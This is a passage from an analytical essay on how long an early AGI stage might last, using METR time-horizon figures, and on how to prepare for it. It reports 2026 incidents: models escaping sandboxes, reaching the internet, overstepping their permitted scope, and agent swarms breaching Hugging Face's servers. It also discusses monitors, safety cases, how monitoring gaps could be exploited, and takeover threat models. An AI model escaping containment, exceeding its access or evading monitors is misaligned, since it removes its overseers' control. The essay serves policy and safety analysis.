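METR's time horizons allow a rough calculation of the gap between the first attempts and the first possible success. Suppose that success requires tasks k times as long as an attempt does. If an attempt requires tasks that take a skilled person a week, for example, a k of 100 means that success requires tasks of about two years. Time horizons grow by doubling, so

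gap = doubling time × log₂(k)

| How much longer the tasks are (k) | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 10 months | about 13 months |
| 100 | about 19 months | about 27 months |
| 1,000 | about 29 months | about 40 months |

METR first measured a doubling time of about seven months for the length of tasks AI models can complete. In January 2026 it published revised figures, with a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. Several groups later estimated about four months.

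The gap grows slowly with k because each doubling of the horizon adds twice as much as the one before. Even if titotal is right that success is a thousand times harder than an attempt in this sense, people would have little more than three years. A takeover may also need to be more reliable than an attempt. If an attempt needs only a 50% success rate and a takeover needs 80%, and the 80% horizon stays about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, the system has to improve by a further factor of five. That adds about nine months at a four-month doubling time.

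The speed of progress may also change. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January figures, estimated recent progress at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. Companies can't expand this training as quickly once it takes up a large part of their computing budgets. At the old seven-month doubling time, the gap for k = 100 would be almost four years.

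### Why task length is a poor measure of power

The calculation relies on the questionable assumption that being able to do longer tasks means having more power. Nobody has measured how long a person would need to take over the world, so every value of k is a guess. Power also depends on money, hardware, the number of copies and the strength of the opponents. The agents at Hugging Face achieved more as a group than one of them could have alone, and their individual time horizons would not have predicted that.

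METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) acknowledged that the link between its measurements and real-world impact was unclear. Forecasters still rely on the measurements heavily, mostly because they have nothing better. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called METR's benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AIs.

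The same multiple of task length can also be a bigger step in difficulty at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. For tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, extra length made almost no difference to how hard the AIs found them. An AI could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly in line with the formula. But METR considered its measurements unreliable above 16 hours with the tasks it had in May 2026, and a takeover would involve much longer tasks.

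Other measures have the same fault. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 was 125 times the best score in March, but no one can say how much more capable Astra was. Lewis's objection rules out any precise forecast of the gap, but a rough one can still be useful if people remember that it could be wrong by several years.

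### Newer figures on speed

Some AI abilities are still growing exponentially, according to measurements published in November 2026 in METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, and models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks than before, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn that abilities relevant to AI research and development are becoming harder to measure.

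Two weeks earlier, METR had published an investigation of Anthropic based on the company's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports its main finding that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If time horizons also grew twice as fast, doubling every two months instead of every four, the gap for k = 100 would shrink from 27 months to 13. That would be the most worrying reading, but the evidence for it is weak because METR's estimate covers only tasks that are easy to check, and before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

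Data from ordinary work suggest a much slower pace. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looked at OpenAI's figures for the tasks its own researchers give to AI. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that the AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. Naam thinks benchmarks favour neat tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messy. If horizons for messy work doubled once a year, the gap for k = 100 would be more than six years.

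People may also give harder jobs to better models, which would make the models' progress look slower than it is. Still, Naam's data are probably the better guide to the parts of a takeover that depend on judgement and unpredictable people, while METR's software tasks are the better guide to hacking. An early AGI could therefore break into computers years before it could keep what it seized, which would leave time for many failed attempts.

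### What people did after the incidents of 2026

A longer early stage would help only if people used the extra time, and the responses to the incidents of 2026 are the first real test of whether they would.

OpenAI paused some of its training twice. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. It stopped part of the training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models.

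That pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily use without its monitors detecting them.

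The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), however, reports that outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI-safety organisation, had found a weakness that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI said it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. The company had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

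Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted scope in internal tests. Shelving the release probably cost OpenAI more than the short pause cost Anthropic.

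The American government chose to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, an approach the vice-president praised (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). At the same time, Trump backed more data centres (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026).

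Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its job is to coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but he does not share the fear that AI could escape human control and says nobody can hold back its development.

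CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies that signed the accord agreed on 3 December to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the same date. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as happened in July.

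### Whether the warnings worked

An optimist can argue that titotal's mechanism is already working. Nobody died in these incidents, yet within weeks companies had stopped profitable work, searched for weaknesses and repaired them. About 700 agents joined the July attack, while the September escape gave one model limited internet access. If mild incidents prompt this much action, a deliberate killing by an AI should prompt far more.

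A pessimist can point out that the September escape came only weeks after the August repairs. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, or 3% of a 27-month gap, and neither stopped all of its work. The accord has no legal force. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's Anthropic investigation, thezvi notes that the companies could choose to stop and that others could stop them. He thinks continuing at this speed would probably kill everyone.

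Anthropic's doubled speed is weak evidence that it ignored its own warnings, though some people cite it as proof. METR measured the acceleration over the year to October 2026, and most of that year had passed before the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in September. The figure does suggest that several weeks of restrictions in the summer had little effect on the company's overall progress.

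Responses to failures so far have mostly fixed particular weaknesses without slowing the growth of the systems' abilities for more than a few weeks. That could be enough if defences improve faster than the systems do, but nobody has measured whether this is happening.

A much deadlier incident might change more. Yudkowsky doubted this in 2021, observing that even a pandemic had not persuaded governments to rush to build more vaccine factories or regulators to move faster than usual. But governments had also closed schools and borders for months, despite the enormous disruption, so they can act drastically when many people are dying.

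## What each picture implies for preparation

Good preparation depends on which kind of system people expect, and a programme designed for one kind can leave them exposed to another. During its 11-day pause in September, for example, OpenAI looked for and repaired holes in its sandboxes. Such repairs are valuable if the main danger is an unreliable system that blunders or oversteps, but they would do little against one that could defeat all human opposition.

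### Three programmes and their gaps

People who expect a weak, teachable learner should train it carefully and give it authority in stages. A shop might let an agent draft refunds for a clerk to approve, later let it approve refunds of up to $50 by itself, and return it to the previous stage whenever it misbehaved. This plan relies on the "baby AGI" argument that a system stays weak long enough for people to correct it.

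Giving an AI authority in stages works only if good behaviour at one stage predicts good behaviour at the next. A system that was hiding its aims would behave well until it had the authority it wanted. And an AI that is bad at office work but very good at breaking into computers may have no harmless first stage.

An unreliable system calls for extensive testing, because rare failures are hard to find. Suppose that an agent completes n independent tasks without a serious failure. The highest failure rate p that is still compatible with this record, at 95% confidence, comes from

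(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

An agent that completes 300 test tasks without a failure might still fail one task in 100. To show that it fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, its owners would need about 30,000 tasks without a failure, and the result would hold only for work that resembled the test.

Since no test will find everything, the owners should also limit actions that nobody can undo. They could keep deleted files for 30 days, delay large payments by a day and store backups where the agent can't reach them. They should practise working without the AI and report incidents so that other companies can learn from them. If Hägele and colleagues are right that future AI failures may look like industrial accidents, the owners can copy much of this from factories and airlines, which already do it.

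Unlike an accident, a capable system might look for gaps in a safety procedure. It could destroy the backups first, or persuade the person who approves large payments to authorize one. A recovery plan also requires people who are still able to carry it out.

If the first AGI or its near successor could overpower everyone, there might be no second attempt. Its developers would have to get its goals right beforehand or not build it. If they held off and were wrong about its power, they would have delayed medicines and other benefits for little gain in safety. A long halt would also deprive researchers of the systems they most need to study. Enforcing a halt everywhere would require governments to take considerable control over computing, which they could abuse.

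The table compares the main measures under each picture.

| Measure | Weak, teachable learner | Capable but unreliable system | Overwhelming system | Helps under all? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority in stages | Main measure | Limits early damage | Fails if the system waits | No |
| Careful training and sound rewards | Main measure | Reduces cheating and overreach | Helps if the values last | Partly |
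| Reliability testing | Helps | Main measure | Little use | No |
| Limits on irreversible actions | Helps | Main measure | Buy time at best | Partly |
| Incident reporting | Helps | Main measure | Helps while systems are still weak | Yes |
| Backups and recovery plans | Help | Main measure | Useless after a takeover | No |
| Stronger computer security | Protects the learner from bad teachers | Contains overreach | Makes escape harder | Yes |
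| Outside evaluators | Help | Help | Help before the system is too strong | Yes |
| Alignment research in advance | Small benefit | Reduces overreach | Main measure | Yes |
| A halt to development | Costs much, gains little | Gives time for repairs | Main measure | No |

Three of the four measures that help under every picture are uncontroversial and much less disruptive than a halt, though none alone would be enough against an overwhelming system. The fourth, alignment research done in advance, is harder to judge because most of its value depends on a picture that many people think unlikely.

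### When an unlikely picture deserves money

An example with invented figures shows how to weigh such a measure. Suppose a government gives the teachable learner a 30% chance, the unreliable system 65% and the overwhelming one 5%. It expects that, without preparation, the learner would cause losses of $10 billion, the unreliable system $500 billion and the overwhelming one $100,000 billion, a little under a year of the world's output. All amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

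| Measure and its supposed effect | Cost | Expected saving | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery plans, which halve the loss from an unreliable system | 50 | 0.65 × 0.5 × 500 = 162.5 | 112.5 |
| Alignment research, which cuts the loss from an overwhelming system by 5% | 50 | 0.05 × 0.05 × 100,000 = 250 | 200 |
| A one-year halt, which cuts that loss by 20% | 2,000 | 0.05 × 0.2 × 100,000 = 1,000 | −1,000 |
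| Allowing only a few firms to build strong models, which cuts that loss by 5% but raises the loss from unreliable systems by 80% | 10 | 250 − 0.65 × 0.8 × 500 = −10 | −20 |

The research is worth more than the recovery plans, although the picture it suits is thirteen times less likely. It would break even if that picture had only a 1% chance of being right. The halt would break even at 10%, so with these losses, someone whose estimate fell between 1% and 10% should pay for research and oppose a halt. The government could afford both the research and the recovery plans, since neither interferes with the other. Restricting models to a few firms fails because it makes another danger worse.

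The conclusion about the halt depends heavily on the assumed loss. If "overwhelming" means that everyone dies, and each life is valued at $10 million, the loss is 800 times larger and a halt is worth its cost at a chance of about one in 8,000. The assumed effects matter just as much. If nobody knows how to do useful alignment research yet, funding it won't help, however great the danger.

### Whether safety work can wait

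Dileep George, an AI researcher who co-founded Numenta and Vicarious and moved to DeepMind in 2022, thinks people will notice problems and adapt to them as AGI gradually develops. He said this in an interview, and Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AGI, wrote a long reply to it.

George and Byrnes both expect AGI to use something like the learning algorithm of the human cortex, and George compares language models to the airships that people built before aeroplanes took over. Neither is enthusiastic about government regulation of large training runs. They disagree about the order of research. George is trying to find out how the cortical algorithm works, while Byrnes wants researchers to learn how to give such a machine kind or docile motives before anyone works that out.

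Byrnes accepts that development will be gradual, but he thinks hardly anyone will pay attention for most of it. A new algorithm that performs worse than language models will interest only a few specialists. By the time it is good enough to alarm people, most of the work needed to build a dangerous AGI may already be done, leaving perhaps two years, or none, to prepare. The machine also wouldn't need a childhood as long as a human's. Ten copies could each talk to a different person for an hour and then merge what they had learned. Byrnes guesses that training to adult competence would take months. The chips to run tens or hundreds of millions of copies may already exist by then.

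He also doubts that people would use the time well. In early 2020, commentators compared COVID deaths so far with flu deaths, while infections grew exponentially. People might likewise take an AGI's small early failures as proof that it causes only small problems, and fix each one in a way that would not work for a larger one. A system planning a coup might give no small warnings. Alignment could also take a long time to solve, even with trial and error.

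George could reply that engineers can't make a machine safe before they know what it is, and that aircraft designers learned from aircraft. Byrnes answers that in the brain, the drives that make people enjoy food or seek out friends are mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, not the cortex. Researchers could therefore study the source of motives without finishing the learning algorithm, as Byrnes is doing.

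The incidents of 2026 partly support both George and Byrnes. Language models caused alarming but limited harm before they could cause a catastrophe, and their developers noticed and responded, as George would expect. But the developers mostly repaired particular weaknesses, as Byrnes feared. Those models also had hundreds of millions of users and many people watching them, and a brain-like algorithm in an obscure laboratory would have neither. For that kind of AGI, I give Byrnes's argument more weight than the record of language models, though his estimate of two years or less is a guess.

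### Resilience as the main policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would prepare much less for an all-powerful AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they treat AI as a powerful general technology, like electricity, that people can keep under control. In slides with the same title, Narayanan says its transformative effects will happen "over decades".

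They favour resilience, which means improving society's ability to deal with unforeseen developments. They think most defences should be placed where attacks arrive rather than inside the model. If a criminal asks a model for a persuasive email, the request often doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or for stealing passwords. Email filters, safer browsers and trained staff can stop the theft however the message was written. The same defences would offer some protection against an AI acting on its own.

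Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. They think people would notice early if an AI followed instructions dangerously literally. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it make important decisions.

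OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra for overstepping in tests fits this account well, but the attack on Hugging Face fits it badly, because those agents took access to the company's servers that nobody had given them. Byrnes makes the same point about people with the example of Joseph Stalin, who manoeuvred his way into a dictatorship that nobody had decided to hand him. Requiring a system to pass a test before people grant it authority does not protect against authority it gets by other means. Resilience still helped Hugging Face, which shut the agents out within days.

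Narayanan and Kapoor admit that policymakers can't just compromise between the two views. Transparency helps under both. But keeping powerful models in few hands, which they call nonproliferation, might contain a superintelligence while concentrating the market and worsening ordinary misuse and abuse of power, so they reject it. Spreading models widely strengthens defenders but risks releasing something nobody can control. They are also wary of settling the matter by multiplying probabilities by losses, as in the example above, though they call that approach tempting. Their caution is justified if people treat the invented odds as measurements. But a government that refuses to estimate the odds still has to decide what to fund, and its choices will imply an estimate.

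People who expect superintelligence reply that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, it may not remain a normal technology. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about the labour market in 2035, but thinks AI could change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. She rejects their assumption that controlling AI needs no technical breakthrough. Yet she thinks their policies may be correct, because if AI is abnormal, it would be dangerous for defenders to slow down while attackers speed up. The two camps disagree much more about deception. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it an engineering problem that developers can test for with AI's help, while people who expect superintelligence think a sufficiently able system would pass every test.

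### Amodei's essays

Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommends it more for its remedies than its warnings. The title refers to humanity's adolescence as much as the machine's. Amodei described "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026) and doubted that our institutions were mature enough for the power they were about to receive.

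He pictures the AI itself as nearly all-powerful. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a phrase Quartz counted 12 times in the essay, where millions of systems cleverer than Nobel laureates work together at machine speed. But he does not accept the usual argument that AI would take over, because he thinks it relies on a hidden assumption that AI would pursue one narrow goal. One commenter on the LessWrong post *On the Adolescence of Technology* objected that people had argued carefully for this conclusion rather than assuming it.

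By September, Amodei wanted developers to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved the same way might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His fear is mainly that stronger systems will overreach, which they could do without wanting to rule.

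Amodei thinks that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying alignment on the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can now learn something from the more capable models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. On this question he is between George and Byrnes, because he wants to learn from real systems but doubts that the ordinary pace of development will leave enough time for it.

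His plan has three steps. Companies would admit outside evaluators, democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, and governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Because laws take time, he wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also favours restricting China's access to advanced chips. The White House has since taken steps towards an incident hotline with China, which would help whichever picture is right.

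*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a possible law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building its own successors), and a controlled pace for the most advanced models. Amodei still thinks a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable. The first three suit an unreliable system whose faults people can find. The speed limits make sense mainly if a system could soon become overwhelmingly powerful.

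thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls Amodei's position the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment". He agrees that careful work solves most problems with today's systems, but doesn't think it will be enough for superintelligence. He also objects that a company trying to lead by example has to stay near the front of the race, which encourages its rivals to go faster. Amodei admits the tension. The case for his plan depends on whether the time it gains is longer than the time the competition takes away, and nobody has good figures for either.

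### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving a METR team such access in October. Evaluators should hold no shares in the company they examine, and METR will publish its own risk assessments.

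NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can remove narrowly defined details, and METR can publicly dispute a removal. Other evaluators work under tighter limits, and SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish.

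METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate review, shows how much these conditions matter, because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from it. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal by saying that the details could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a reasonable concern, since publishing them would add to the danger METR was measuring. But without the evidence, readers have to trust METR. That is better than having to trust Anthropic, as they did before, but the improvement is limited while companies choose their own evaluators.

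Evaluators are most useful against an unreliable system in a badly run organisation. Someone reading the internal messages at OpenAI in early July might have connected the improvised message board with the breakdown that followed. Evaluators would be no better placed than the staff against a system that could deceive everyone, so they would have to raise the alarm before anyone trained it.

### Safety cases and audits

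A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to industries where failures can kill and examines how it should apply to advanced AI. A safety case usually starts with one claim, such as "no agent in this training run will do serious harm outside the company", and breaks it into smaller claims that people can check.

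On 28 September OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The documents would cover whether training is teaching the model to misbehave, whether the sandbox will contain it, and whether monitors will catch what gets past the sandbox. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* presents full safety cases as a long-term aim, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee and the arguments are not yet as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

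After one OpenAI team makes the case that a training run is safe, another employee writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in it, and the team has to respond. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then decide, and any one of them can stop the run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody answers an urgent alarm in time, according to 卜淑情 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. But all these reviewers work for OpenAI, so to veto a run, one of them would have to hold up a project that colleagues and investors are waiting for.

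By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to staff use, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. These steps grant a model authority in stages, which is the main measure the child picture implies, and contain it heavily while the company trusts it least.

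Several layers of protection are better than one, but the number of attempts matters. Suppose that a sandbox, a network barrier and a monitor each miss one escape attempt in ten, and that their failures are independent. Only one attempt in 1,000 gets past all three. Yet if 700 agents each try once, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999^700 ≈ 0.50

or about half. If the agents share what they learn, as they did in July, the chance is higher. A safety case that calculated only the risk from a single agent could therefore be correct at every step and still give the wrong answer for the whole run.

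OpenAI also wants rivals to accept common limits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary published on 1 December, describes a plan under which developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate at each new level of ability. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but the plan doesn't specify the threshold or how a company would pass. Under both safety cases and Amodei's voluntary steps, a company that waits alone is at a disadvantage, which agreed thresholds would reduce.

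Illinois's audit law, SB 315, belongs with the measures for unreliable systems. An auditor can compare a company's conduct with its written procedures and check that alarms work and that somebody answers them. Such an audit can't establish that a model's values will hold when it becomes much more powerful. But a company can't withdraw from a legal duty when the findings become embarrassing, as it can from the voluntary White House accord or from evaluations done at its invitation.
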